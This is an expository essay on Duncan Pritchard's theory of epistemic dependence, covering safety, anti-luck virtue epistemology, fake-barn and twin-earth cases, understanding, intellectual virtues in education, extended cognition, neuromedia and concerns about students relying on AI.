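# Duncan Pritchard on Epistemic Dependence and Knowledge

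## What Pritchard means by epistemic dependence

Duncan Pritchard is Distinguished Professor of Philosophy at the University of California, Irvine, and works on epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Silva (2025) reports in *Interview Duncan H. Pritchard* that Pritchard also directs a center there on knowledge, technology and society and leads a project to promote intellectual virtues such as curiosity and humility among students. Pritchard argues that knowledge involves epistemic dependence, meaning that whether a person knows something can depend heavily on factors outside that person's own thinking, such as the honesty of an informant or the presence of convincing fakes nearby.

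People learn most of what they know from others. They learn their date of birth from their parents and the distance to the sun from a teacher, and hardly anyone checks. If these are cases of knowledge, a person can know something after doing rather little to find it out. This raises the question of how much the knower must contribute. If knowers must contribute nearly everything, people know far less than they think, but if they need not contribute anything, a gullible person who happens to meet an honest stranger knows as much as a careful person does.

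Before Pritchard used the phrase, John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, applied it to the way laypeople rely on experts. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, though he did not have the evidence, and that relativity physics is correct, though he lacked the mathematics to read the work supporting it. In each case, he had good reason to think that someone else had good reasons. Hardwig argued that someone who tried to escape this reliance everywhere would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, so it is sometimes more rational not to think for oneself.

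Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this and left readers to choose between them. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

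Pritchard keeps the individual as the knower and asks what the individual must contribute to knowledge. His answer comes from a general theory of knowledge in which other people are only one of the outside factors that matter.

### Luck, ability and safety

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, starts from two intuitions about what separates knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. One is that a person who knows something did not get it right by luck. The other is that they got it right through their cognitive ability, such as perceiving, remembering or reasoning well. Pritchard thinks these are separate demands, and his theory rests on that claim. People often treat them as one because the usual way to avoid being right by luck is to be good at finding things out.

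Pritchard takes knowledge to exclude veritic luck, which is luck in a belief's being true. A gambler who correctly calls a coin toss is lucky in this way, because his belief could just as well have been false given how he formed it. Some other kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge. In *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, J. Adam Carter imagines a student who learns an obscure fact about Napoleon only because a computer glitch put her in a better professor's class. She knows the fact even though she was lucky to learn it.

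Pritchard's test is whether the belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. To apply the test, we hold fixed the basis of the belief, which is how the person actually came to hold it, and consider slightly different situations in which the person forms a belief on that same basis. If the basis easily yields false beliefs in those situations, the original belief is unsafe, even though it is true.

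The test covers any belief the basis would produce, including beliefs in other propositions. Pritchard's example is Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, is broken and produces random answers. It happens to display 156. The belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could not have been false, so it would pass a test applied only to that belief. But trusting the display could easily have led her to believe that the answer was 41. Her belief is therefore unsafe, and she does not know that 12 × 13 = 156.

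Pritchard holds that error in the closest situations rules out knowledge and error in remote ones does not, with a sliding scale in between. Suppose that Ernie drops a bag down the rubbish chute of his apartment block and believes, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement. He knows this if the chute is clear, but not if there is a snag on which the bag could very easily have caught, even though the bag did arrive and his thinking is the same in both cases. The example also counts against an older test, defended by Robert Nozick, on which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Ernie fails that test even when the chute is clear, because he would still have believed that the bag was in the basement if it had got stuck.

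The lottery example shows that a belief can be very probably true and still "could easily have been false". Lottie has a ticket for a fair lottery with very long odds. The draw has taken place, but she has not heard the result. She reflects on the odds and concludes that her ticket lost, which it did. If the odds against her were, for illustration, ten million to one, her belief was about 99.99999 percent likely to be true. Pritchard nevertheless holds that she does not know she lost. Suppose instead that she reads the result in a reliable newspaper that misprints one lottery result in every hundred thousand. Her risk of error is about a hundred times higher, but in this case she does know that she lost.

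Pritchard's explanation is that error was closer in the first case. Very little had to change for Lottie to hold the winning ticket, and she would have reasoned in the same way. For the newspaper to mislead her, a reliable publication had to print the wrong numbers, which he treats as a larger change. He also cites psychological research in which people rated an event as riskier when it seemed close to happening, even though they knew it was no more probable than one that seemed remote.

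The weak point is the measure of closeness. A misprint may need only one slip of a finger, which is not obviously a bigger change than a lottery ball bouncing differently. In discussing Ernie, Pritchard says that judgments about knowledge shift together with judgments about how close the error was, and he counts this in favor of safety. This is decent evidence that the two are connected, but it helps less when people disagree about whether someone knows, because they may disagree about closeness too. In later work, including *Anti-risk epistemology and negative epistemic dependence*, Pritchard recasts the idea in terms of risk instead of luck, which he thinks gives a better rationale for safety.

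### Why safety is not enough

Pritchard once argued that a true belief needs only to meet a suitable anti-luck condition to be knowledge. He describes the 2012 paper as an apostasy, and the case of Temp does most to explain the change.

Temp finds out the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading fluctuates at random within a certain range. But a helper hidden in the room controls the thermostat and, whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, brings the room to the temperature it shows. Every belief Temp forms this way is true and could not easily have been false, so his beliefs are safe. Still, he surely does not know the temperature, because the temperature follows the reading instead of the other way round. He would still lack knowledge if he had good reasons to trust the thermometer. Pritchard argues that a stricter version of safety would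 not exclude the case either, since any condition of this type only requires belief and fact to match across a range of situations, and the helper guarantees that they do.

Temp's success owes nothing to his own ability. One might therefore drop the luck condition and define knowledge through ability alone, as true belief that is *because of* the believer's cognitive ability. This view is robust virtue epistemology, which Pritchard calls "strong" virtue epistemology in his 2012 paper. Its best-known defenders are John Greco and Ernest Sosa, and Fernando Broncano-Berrocal distinguishes their readings of "because of" in *Epistemic Dependence and Cognitive Ability*. Greco requires the ability to explain why the person got things right, while Sosa requires the success to manifest the ability, much as a glass that shatters manifests its fragility.

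The words "because of" matter in cases like Roddy's. Roddy looks into a field, sees what looks like a sheep and believes there is a sheep there. He is actually looking at a sheep-shaped object, but a real sheep is hidden behind it. Roddy has good eyesight and a true belief, but his eyesight is not why the belief is true. Such cases are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used similar ones in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Robust virtue epistemology can deny that Roddy has knowledge without mentioning luck, which Pritchard admired. He told Michel Croce (2017), in *Conversation with Duncan Pritchard*, that he had wanted to make the view defensible, partly because it explained the value of knowledge so simply. On this view, knowledge is valuable because it is an achievement, like an archer's skillful hit.

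Lottie's case is harder for robust virtue epistemology. She reasoned well about the odds and reached the truth, and it is hard to name anything besides her reasoning that explains her success. The view therefore seems to imply that she knows.

Pritchard's definition of knowledge, anti-luck virtue epistemology, keeps both the safety condition and the ability condition. A person knows something if and only if their true belief is safe and is the product of relevant cognitive abilities, so that this safe success is to a significant degree creditable to their cognitive agency. Cognitive agency means the person's own exercise of such abilities. An ability is a reliable disposition to form beliefs that fits with the person's other ways of forming them. Lottie, Mathema and Roddy don't meet the safety condition, and Temp doesn't meet the ability condition.

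Greco requires the success to be *primarily* creditable to the believer's ability, whereas Pritchard requires only that a *significant* share of the credit go to it. He can require less because his safety condition deals with luck separately. His ability condition can therefore be lenient enough to count a visitor who believes a stranger's directions as knowing the way. He does not say how large a share is significant, so his definition only partly settles how much a knower must contribute.

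To explain why knowledge would have two parts, Pritchard borrows Edward Craig's idea that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. Pritchard points out that a "reliable" informant can be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose word can be relied on. For example, a man might wrongly think he can foresee the results of horse races, while his powerful wife fixes the races to protect his illusion. Anyone who knows about the wife can safely bet on his predictions, even though he has no ability to foresee the results. Pritchard thinks a concept that grew out of the search for informants would come to require both kinds of reliability. He calls this a "just so" story, and it can make the two-part structure less surprising but does little to prove it.

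### Carter's objection

Carter doubts that the two conditions are independent. He accepts that a belief can be safe without being the product of ability, but he rejects Pritchard's argument that a success can be fully creditable to ability and still be too lucky to be knowledge. That argument rests on the case of Barney, who looks at a real barn in a district where almost everything else that looks like a barn is a façade. Pritchard says that Barney's success is primarily creditable to his eyesight, but that Barney does not know he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake.

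Carter replies that "success" is ambiguous. It can mean that Barney *has* a true belief, or that the belief he has *is true*. Carter compares a golfer who hits a fine shot from 300 yards and sees the ball drop into the hole. The golfer deserves credit for the clean, accurate shot, but not for the ball going in, which wind and bounce decided. To test whether a success is primarily creditable to a skill, Carter holds fixed everything the skill contributed and looks at nearby situations. If most of them are failures, the success is not primarily creditable to the skill. Barney fails this test because most of the "barns" around him are façades. Luck matters to knowledge only when it bears on whether the belief is true, so Carter thinks ability should be judged against success in the second sense. On this reading, the ability condition already excludes Barney's kind of luck, and his case gives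 no reason to add a second condition.

This is a good objection to the argument from Barney, though the golfer is an imperfect parallel. No one has the skill to hole a ball from 300 yards on any course, whereas Barney's eyesight is good enough for the barn he is looking at. It is also unclear how much Carter's test changes. It counts failures in nearby situations, much as safety does, so the anti-luck condition may just have moved inside the ability condition.

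The lottery case is harder for Carter to explain. Lottie's reasoning leads to a true belief in nearly all nearby situations, so she still gets credit under his test, even though she does not know. Carter offers the test as only one way for credit to fail, so a defender of robust virtue epistemology could look for another, but it would have to be sensitive to a single close possibility of error. Carter also sets aside the argument from testimony because he thinks it does not support the independence of the two conditions, but it seems to help indirectly. If people can know things largely by trusting others, the ability condition has to be weak, and a weak ability condition will not exclude luck by itself. The two-part account can therefore do without the Barney case, as long as the verdicts about lotteries and testimony are correct.

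### The thesis

Pritchard (2015) made the idea explicit in *Epistemic dependence*. As Broncano-Berrocal quotes it, the thesis is that whether a person's undefeated support for a true belief amounts to knowledge can depend significantly on factors outside the person's cognitive agency. "Undefeated" means, roughly, that the person has no unanswered reason for doubt. The outside factors can help make a belief knowledge (positive epistemic dependence) or prevent it from being knowledge (negative epistemic dependence). Pritchard does not hold that all knowledge depends on outside factors to this extent. Showing that some does would be enough to refute robust virtue epistemologists, who hold that none does.

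Broncano-Berrocal also distinguishes the thesis from two similar-sounding claims. The first is that knowing something depends on a fact that makes it true. Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, but Pritchard's thesis concerns beliefs that are already true. The second is that the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued for this by imagining a planet where the stuff that looks and behaves like water is a different chemical, so the inhabitants' "water" thoughts are about that chemical and not H2O. Pritchard's question arises whether or not Putnam is right, because two people could share a true belief with exactly the same content, support it equally well, and differ in whether they know it.

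## How dependence can give knowledge or take it away

The usual example of positive epistemic dependence is a visitor who asks for directions. Jennifer Lackey used the case to argue that people do not deserve credit for everything they know. In Pritchard's version, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city, asks the first person she meets how to reach her destination, and believes the answer. The passer-by knows the area and gives her correct directions. On most accounts of testimony (learning from what others tell us), Jenny now knows the way.

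Jenny does not trust blindly. Pritchard assumes that she would have walked on if the first person had been obviously mad or obviously a tourist. She would not have followed directions that were plainly false, and a vague, shifty or hostile manner would have made her suspicious. Someone who believed whatever anyone said would not gain knowledge even from an honest stranger.

But Jenny's discretion explains only a small part of her success. She would have believed almost any normal-looking resident, including one who was confidently mistaken. She has the right directions mainly because this person knew the area and told her the truth. Pritchard therefore thinks her success is partly, but not primarily, creditable to her ability. If a robust virtue epistemologist insists that she trust less and check more, until the success is mostly her own, then Jenny as described does not know the way, and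 people do not know most of what they believe because someone told them. Pritchard regards this as a kind of skepticism about testimony.

Jenny also depends on people she never meets. When we count her as knowing, we assume that the locals are not conspiring to mislead visitors. Kallestrup reports in *From Epistemic Anti-Individualism to Epistemic Humility* that Sanford Goldberg calls this kind of reliance diffuse dependence. It is dependence on a wider community, whose members monitor and police what people tell one another, as distinct from direct dependence on a speaker. Broncano-Berrocal gives primary schools as an example. A six-year-old cannot judge whether her teacher knows any history, but the school makes sure that the people who teach her are mostly reliable.

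Pritchard's ability condition seems to demand little of a child who learns from her teachers. Her belief is safe mostly because of the school, and her own judgment contributes very little. In that respect the school resembles the hidden helper in the thermometer case, where Pritchard denies that Temp has knowledge. He can point to a difference in what he calls direction of fit, since the helper changes the facts to match the reading, whereas the school chooses teachers whose statements match the facts. This difference explains why Temp's case is worse, but not how much the child must contribute, and Pritchard still has to count her small contribution as significant.

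### Fake barns and twin earth

Barney, who sees a real barn surrounded by barn façades, is the standard example of negative epistemic dependence. He relies on himself far more than Jenny does, since he sees the barn with his own eyes in good conditions, yet Pritchard denies that he knows it is a barn.

Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, uses archery to show how this differs from an ordinary Gettier case. Suppose an archer shoots well, but a dog grabs the arrow in flight and sticks it in the target. The hit is not the archer's achievement, because something intervened between the skill and the success. Roddy's luck with the hidden sheep is of this intervening kind. Now suppose the dog leaps for the arrow and just misses. The archer could easily have failed, but the hit is still an achievement. Pritchard calls this environmental luck, and it is the kind Barney has. If achievements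 are compatible with environmental luck but knowledge is not, then knowledge is not simply an achievement of the believer's ability.

Greco has replied that abilities are relative to environments. On this view, Barney can pick out barns in ordinary countryside but not among façades, so he lacks the relevant ability in this district. Pritchard answers with the example of a pianist. Nobody would test her ability by making her play underwater, so we do relativize abilities to environments, but only coarsely. She uses the same ability indoors and on a sunny lawn. If she plays in a room surrounded by water, and the walls could give way at any moment, she could very easily have been underwater, but she is still using her ordinary ability. Pritchard thinks Barney is likewise using his ordinary ability to spot barns.

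The pianist example does not quite settle the matter, because one may still think that a district full of façades is the wrong place to exercise an ability to spot barns. Jesper Kallestrup and Pritchard devised a cleaner case in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Twin Earth* (2014), adapting Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where a different substance looks like water.

A thought experiment compares two thinkers, one on earth and one on "epistemic twin earth". They are physically identical down to the smallest particle and have the same history, and neither knows any chemistry. Each has real water in front of her and forms a true belief about it. Broncano-Berrocal gives the belief as "water is wet", but "this is water" makes the possible error easier to see. The case separates three sets of conditions.

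| Conditions | Meaning | Thinker on earth | Thinker on twin earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Where she is when she forms the belief | Water | Water |
| Regional | Where she could easily have been at about that time | Water | Includes the look-alike |
| Global | Where she typically forms beliefs of this kind | Water | Water |

Only the regional conditions differ. The thinker on twin earth could easily have come across the look-alike and would have taken it for water on the same basis. Her belief is therefore unsafe, so Kallestrup and Pritchard conclude that she does not know, while her counterpart on earth does.

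They built the case to block the appeal to environments. If an ability is relative to the conditions in which a person normally uses it, both thinkers have it, because their global conditions match. If exercising it depends on the person's actual surroundings, those match too. The thinkers differ only in what one of them could easily have met but did not, and Pritchard thinks nobody would say that this alone affects whether she is exercising an ability. The two therefore show exactly the same ability, but only one has knowledge.

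Kallestrup gives a version with testimony. A competent hearer learns from reliable speakers in a community that polices testimony well. Someone then moves her, without her noticing, to a community where third parties screen out reliable speakers, so most of the people she meets seem competent but are untrustworthy. By chance, she hears something true from one of the few reliable speakers left. Her skills have not changed, but she no longer gains knowledge. The same sort of hidden management that lets the schoolchild know things can stop a more capable adult from knowing them.

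The cases of Jenny and Barney together pose a problem for robust virtue epistemology. Jenny knows and Barney doesn't, even though Barney's eyesight accounts for most of his success and Jenny's abilities contribute less to hers. Any ability requirement strict enough to exclude Barney will therefore exclude Jenny too, so changing the amount of ability that knowledge requires cannot solve the problem.

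Pritchard's two-part theory explains why Jenny has knowledge and Barney does not. Jenny's belief is safe because the people around her are honest and know their city, and the theory then requires only a significant contribution from her. Barney contributes plenty, but his belief is unsafe. The theory also explains why people need to take more care in some places than in others. If half the city's residents lied, Jenny would have to question and check much more before her belief was safe.

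This argument assumes that Barney and the thinker on twin earth lack knowledge. Robust virtue epistemologists can escape the dilemma by saying that both have knowledge, and Pritchard says that his opponents increasingly do so.

### From luck to risk

Pritchard answers by recasting the anti-luck condition in terms of risk in *Anti-risk epistemology and negative epistemic dependence* (published online in 2017 and in print in 2020), partly for a technical reason. On his account of luck, an event is lucky if it happens but would not have happened in very similar circumstances. Applied strictly, this makes a true belief lucky whenever the person could easily have failed to form a true belief on the same basis, including by forming no belief at all.

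To illustrate the problem, Pritchard describes someone who remembers that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, but whose confidence comes and goes for no good reason. In very similar circumstances, they would have had the same memory but suspended judgment. The strict formula implies that they do not know the date, which seems wrong because their memory never leads them into error.

Assessing risk avoids this problem because it starts with an event to be avoided, such as a plane crash. For knowledge, Pritchard says, that event is forming a false belief on the same basis as the actual belief. Suspending judgment is not such an event, so the hesitant person still knows. Focusing on risk also gives a better reason for counting errors about other propositions, as Mathema's case requires, because the event to be avoided is any false belief formed on that basis.

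Pritchard also thinks risk explains what is wrong on twin earth. We judge luck by looking back from an outcome, and risk by looking ahead to possible outcomes. A journalist narrowly missed by a sniper's bullet is lucky, but the luck is alarming because it shows how much danger the journalist was in. Pritchard thinks we similarly care about luck in our beliefs because we care about the risk of error. He argues that this explains why negative dependence rules out knowledge even when the threat is only something that could easily have happened. The thinker on twin earth was at high risk of error, although nothing in her actual surroundings misled her.

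Pritchard then accuses robust virtue epistemologists of inconsistency, because they agree that Roddy lacks knowledge but accept the same level of risk of error in Barney's case. However, they deny that Roddy knows because his eyesight does not account for the truth of his belief, not because he ran a high risk of error. They can therefore accept Barney's risk without contradicting themselves.

Without the charge of inconsistency, Pritchard still has a more modest but useful point. If we must decide in advance whether to rely on what the thinker on twin earth says about the liquids she comes across, we do not yet know that the liquid in front of her is water, so her risk of error should worry us. This fits the idea about good informants that he borrows from Craig. It is less clear why the risk should still count against her once we know that she was looking at real water.

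### What Greco and Sosa can say

Greco and Sosa read "because of" differently, so they can resist the dilemma in different ways. Jenny's case is a serious problem for Greco, since her informant seems to explain more of her success than she does. Greco could require only partial credit, but Kallestrup objects that the view would then lose its answer to ordinary Gettier cases. Roddy's eyesight contributes something to his having a true belief about the field, so if partial credit is enough, it is hard to see why he does not know.

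Sosa has more options here because, on his reading, a success can be credited to an ability even when other things also explain it. The glass's shattering manifests its fragility, even though it also shattered because someone lost his temper and threw it. Similarly, Jenny's success might manifest both her judgment of people and her informant's knowledge of the city. Roddy's true belief would still not manifest his eyesight at all, so Sosa does not obviously lose his answer to the Gettier case.

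Sosa accepts that someone can have knowledge despite environmental luck, a result Pritchard wants to avoid. In his example, a person sees a red surface in normal light, but a hidden joker controls both the surface and the lighting and could just as easily have shown them a white surface under red light. Sosa thinks the person knows that the surface is red, at least in a basic sense, and on this view Barney knows too.

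This position is consistent, and Barney's case alone may not be enough reason to give it up. But by the same reasoning, the thinker on twin earth knows that she is looking at water, and presumably a visitor who happens to ask the one honest person in a city of liars knows the way. It is much harder to accept that the visitor knows.

Sosa might instead try to distinguish the two thinkers by their situations. Kallestrup reports that, for Sosa, a complete competence consists of its seat (the underlying skill), the shape the person is in, and the situation. If "situation" covered what a person could easily have encountered, the thinker on twin earth would lack the complete competence. But the part of competence that distinguished the two thinkers would then lie outside her, which is close to what Pritchard argues. He and Kallestrup argue against this kind of dispositional view in *Dispositional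 Robust Virtue Epistemology versus Anti-luck Virtue Epistemology*, again using twin earth and testimony.

### Precautionary abilities

Broncano-Berrocal accepts Pritchard's verdicts about testimony and twin earth and tries to explain them through ability alone. He thinks Kallestrup and Pritchard overlook what he calls precautionary abilities, which are abilities to hold back when necessary. A sniper shows skill by not firing in a strong wind, and a person shows a cognitive skill by not judging a color in bad light. In good conditions, a precautionary ability works properly by staying inactive. It can fail by being reckless, letting a person form a belief in bad conditions, or by being overprotective, stopping a belief in good ones. On his account, knowledge is a true belief that manifests both the ability to form true beliefs and the ability to withhold belief when necessary.

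Suppose someone looks at a real Kandinsky in a museum where forgeries have replaced many of the paintings. Normally she would not know that it is a Kandinsky. But if she wore computerized glasses that alerted her to forgeries, she would know, because she would have withheld belief in front of a fake. Similarly, a thinker on twin earth who could detect the look-alike liquid would know that she was looking at water. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that nearby fakes destroy knowledge only when a person's precautionary abilities are not sensitive to them.

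That conclusion is plausible, but Pritchard can accept it too. The glasses make the belief safe, so the museum visitor also knows on his theory. The two original thinkers are a better test, because they have the same precautionary abilities. Broncano-Berrocal answers that only the thinker on earth *manifests* hers. Dispositions manifest only in suitable conditions, as salt manifests its solubility in water but not in gasoline. He says that precautionary abilities need suitable regional conditions as well as suitable local ones, and that the regional conditions on twin earth are unsuitable.

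The salt example counts against Broncano-Berrocal. Salt that someone stirs into water manifests its solubility even if that person very nearly reached for the gasoline. Whether an ordinary disposition manifests doesn't depend on what nearly happened, so he needs a special rule for precautionary abilities. He limits the rule sensibly. The museum visitor's ability has to be sensitive to the forgeries she could easily have looked at, but not to how easily she could have lost her sight. He adopts the rule because knowledge depends partly on what could easily have happened, which is also Pritchard's reason for a separate safety condition. He keeps the claim that knowledge comes from ability alone, but only by giving an unusual account of what it takes to manifest an ability.

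His treatment of testimony is more convincing. He rejects what he calls the hindrance thesis, that a speaker's contribution makes the hearer's own contribution less significant. When salt dissolves in water, the result manifests both the salt's solubility and the water's power to dissolve it, and neither contribution lessens the other. Similarly, Jenny's abilities need the informant's knowledge in order to be manifested. This is a good reason not to treat credit as a fixed sum that speaker and hearer must divide. But it does not show that Jenny contributes very much, and Pritchard already agrees that she contributes something.

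Broncano-Berrocal also allows that people may not be very good at detecting deception. They can still learn from others because most speakers are honest and hearers tend to believe them, so their precautionary abilities rarely stop them from forming beliefs they should form. But a completely gullible person's caution would interfere even less. Jenny differs from that person in the few cases where she would have walked away, and otherwise the honesty of the people around her keeps her beliefs true. Broncano-Berrocal does not deny this dependence and argues that robust virtue epistemology can allow for it, but his version can do so only because it lets a person's surroundings help determine which abilities she manifests.

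## When dependence weakens a person's own thinking

Pritchard sees nothing wrong with Jenny learning the way from a stranger. But someone who learned everything like this could know a great deal and still be unable to explain or question any of it. Pritchard holds that understanding and good intellectual character require more of a person's own agency than knowledge does, so dependence can do harm even when the person gains plenty of knowledge.

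### Knowledge and understanding

In Pritchard's best-known illustration, a child asks why his house burned down, and his parent correctly tells him that faulty wiring was the cause. The child now knows why the house burned down, but he does not understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

Pritchard (2018), in *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, also uses mathematics to distinguish knowledge from understanding. A student can know that a principle is true from an expert's word alone. To understand it, she must grasp why it is true and how its parts relate, and be able to use it as well as repeat it. People can therefore acquire knowledge passively, but understanding is always active.

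In *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, Malfatti (2021) replies that people depend on others for understanding in the same ways they do for knowledge. She accepts that some help leaves the credit with the person who receives it. If a stranger at an airport mentions a gate change and I check the screen, my knowledge rests on what I saw. But if a pillar blocks my view at the theater and my neighbor whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona, my knowledge rests on what my neighbor saw.

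Malfatti thinks understanding can depend on someone else in this second way too. On her account, a person understands an event when a theory makes it fit with the rest of what they believe. They must grasp the theory, have good reason to think it at least as good as the alternatives, and end up with mostly true beliefs. Suppose Sherlock Holmes works out that an escaped orangutan killed a woman in a locked apartment. Watson follows the theory and sees how it explains the scene, but he relies on Holmes's judgment that no other theory is better. Malfatti concludes that Watson understands the death and that Holmes deserves most of the credit.

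This is a good objection to the view Malfatti attributes to Pritchard, that understanding is always mainly the person's own achievement. Few people who understand why the climate is warming have compared the rival explanations themselves. But Malfatti also says that nobody else can grasp Holmes's theory for Watson, and grasping the explanation is what the child in the house fire has not done. Holmes deserves credit for finding the explanation, but it is less clear that he deserves credit for Watson's grasp of it. Pritchard can therefore still claim, more modestly, that understanding always requires some work that a person cannot leave to an informant.

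### What education is for

The difference matters most in schools. In *Cultivating Intellectual Virtues*, Pritchard (2022) argues that if education aimed only to give students useful facts and skills, rote learning might be the best method, and a security guard might do as well as a teacher. But students who have only memorized their multiplication tables may not understand multiplication, and will struggle to work out anything new from what they have learned.

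Pritchard holds that the main epistemic aim of education is to develop intellectual character, especially intellectual virtues such as curiosity, humility and tenacity. Students still need facts, since nobody can learn chemistry without knowing something about the periodic table. The aim is that they can explain and defend what they know and keep learning without a teacher.

An intellectual virtue is more than skill at critical thinking, because it includes caring about the truth. A lawyer may weigh evidence brilliantly but care only about winning. Virtues also lie between two vices, so a person can have too little curiosity or waste it on pointless questions. Eyesight, by contrast, cannot be too good. Pritchard also thinks intellectual virtues are part of living well, whereas it is reasonable to let an ordinary skill lapse when it stops being useful.

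Pritchard uses mental arithmetic as an example of a skill that has become less useful. Until 1971, Britain had 12 pennies to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound, so shoppers had to do hard sums in their heads. Decimal coins and calculators removed much of that need. In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, he rejects the complaint that schools have lowered their standards by letting children use machines for such sums.

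Some evidence suggests that teaching can improve intellectual character. Pritchard describes a project in which prisoners at two Scottish prisons took an introductory philosophy course and joined discussion seminars for a couple of months. At the start, they gave up quickly on difficult problems and struggled to follow one another's reasoning. By the end, they persisted for longer, explained themselves better and worked together more. Pritchard claims only that they had gained skills that intellectual virtue requires, not that they had become virtuous. He reports no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the course.

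### When a device becomes part of a person's ability

If education should develop a student's own abilities, relying on technology might seem to defeat the purpose of education. Pritchard tries to avoid this conclusion by appealing to extended cognition, the thesis that a device outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended it in 1998 with the example of Otto, who has dementia and uses a notebook in place of his failing memory.

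Pritchard compares two ways of teaching arithmetic. In one, a teacher uses a whiteboard until the student can do the sums in her head and no longer needs it. In the other, the student learns what adding and multiplying are, then learns to use a calculator for harder sums because she will nearly always have one. Pritchard thinks the calculator can become part of the second student's ability, so teaching her to use it extends her abilities. If that is the aim, he adds, it could make sense to let her use the calculator in an exam.

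In *Extended virtue epistemology*, Pritchard (2018) explains that a device is part of a person's ability when it does the job a comparable biological ability would do, she uses it just as fluently, and it works together with her other abilities. Sight and memory work together in this way. What someone sees may remind her of something, and the memory may change where she looks next. If what she sees conflicts with what she remembers, she notices and adjusts, perhaps by discounting one or waiting for more evidence. A device integrated in this way is part of her cognitive character, and what she learns through it is to her credit. She does not need separate evidence that it is reliable, just as people do not usually check their memory before trusting it.

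A device that a person merely consults does not meet these conditions. Someone who looks up the number of Saturn's moons on a phone is aware that the answer came from the phone, which remains an instrument. Pritchard doubts that even Otto's notebook qualifies, because reading a notebook is not much like remembering. He thinks a smartwatch might qualify after long use, since a glance at it can prompt memories that affect what the wearer does and looks up next.

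If a student investigates how reliable her device is and uses it for that reason, Pritchard says it becomes an instrument again. His account therefore has the odd consequence that careful use tends not to count as extended cognition, while unreflective use can. That makes extension a doubtful goal for a school. Pritchard imagines a child who has extended knowledge of countless facts but never questions them or uses them to investigate anything, and he says the education system that produced her would be seriously deficient.

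### The neuromedia thought experiment

Pritchard considers an extreme case of this worry, neuromedia, a term he borrows from Michael Lynch for information technology that works so closely with the brain that people often cannot tell when they are using it. Finding out how many moons Saturn has once meant a trip to the library, and now it takes a few seconds on a phone. With neuromedia, the answer would come to mind as soon as the question did, and it would feel like remembering. The technology might be an implant or built into the person's surroundings. Pritchard assumes that it works properly and that nobody uses it to deceive people.

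Schools could then stop teaching much of what they teach now. Students would not need to memorize large numbers of facts, and language lessons would have little point if anyone could immediately speak any language. Schools could also drop much of arithmetic and navigation.

Many people feel that something would be wrong with depending on technology this much. Gaultier (2021), in *When is epistemic dependence disvaluable?*, uses neuromedia to ask when and why such dependence is bad. He observes that the problem has been surprisingly hard to identify, and he rejects several explanations that seem natural. Pritchard agrees that people would be vulnerable if the technology failed, but he does not think that dependence is bad in itself, since so much ordinary knowledge depends on outside factors. He is more concerned with whether people have the intellectual virtues to manage their dependence.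 Someone who has them will take care not to rely on the technology too much and will adapt better if it stops working.

Pritchard argues that people cannot hand these virtues over to technology. When Watson and Holmes look at the same room, Watson sees the open window and the revolver, while Holmes realizes that someone has faked the murder scene. An implant could give Watson extraordinary eyesight but would not make him observant. Holmes decides what to look for, cares about finding the truth and ignores details that don't matter. Such virtues guide a person's other abilities, including any that technology has extended.

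Pritchard tests the argument on an imagined gadget that seems to supply a virtue. It questions a woman whenever she jumps to a conclusion, and using it becomes second nature to her. Pritchard accepts that she now has an extended skill, but it may be only a habit. It becomes a virtue only if she cares about the truth and endorses the habit for that reason. Once she does, he says, she is deliberately using the gadget for her own ends, so it is an instrument and no longer part of her thinking.

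The last step is weak because, as Pritchard says in his 2022 chapter, people need reflection to acquire an intellectual virtue but not to exercise it once they have mastered it. If so, the woman could think hard about the gadget, decide that it helps her reach the truth, and then go back to using it automatically. The gadget could then be part of how she exercises a virtue. Carter even argues that some extreme forms of cognitive enhancement might be part of virtuous intellectual autonomy.

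The stronger part of Pritchard's argument concerns motivation. The gadget can remind the woman to check her reasoning, but it cannot care about the truth for her. This does not show that she will keep caring, since technology can take away opportunities to practice a virtue even if it cannot replace it. Turner (2022), in *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance*, argues that neuromedia could weaken people's disposition to persist with difficult intellectual problems.

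### AI in the classroom

Pritchard now applies this argument to AI. He told Silva in 2025 that if people think of education as just supplying skills and knowledge, AI will replace the whole sector before long. He also said that students who simply hand their learning over to AI would learn nothing. He and his colleagues are studying whether students who take part in his virtues project at Irvine are more likely to use AI with integrity. He called the early signs promising, but gave no figures.

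In an interview with Aaron James, the chair of his department, Pritchard used the example of an essay. AI can write one, but a student develops intellectual virtues by doing the reading, reasoning and arguing that go into it, and those virtues will decline over time if the student skips that work. Pritchard has written a paper on the subject, *Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will*. He explained that people normally get smarter with technology by using high-level abilities, such as the virtues, to decide which lower-level tasks to hand over. The danger with AI is that people will hand over the high-level work too.

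This is in tension with his earlier view that a device can become part of someone's thinking without any reflection on their part. The tension is clear in an April 2026 conference talk, *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*. According to its abstract, AI will become part of students' thinking, and this will make matters worse, because using it will feel as natural as remembering and students will have less reason to develop their own abilities. Pritchard had previously used extended cognition to ease worries about technology in schools.

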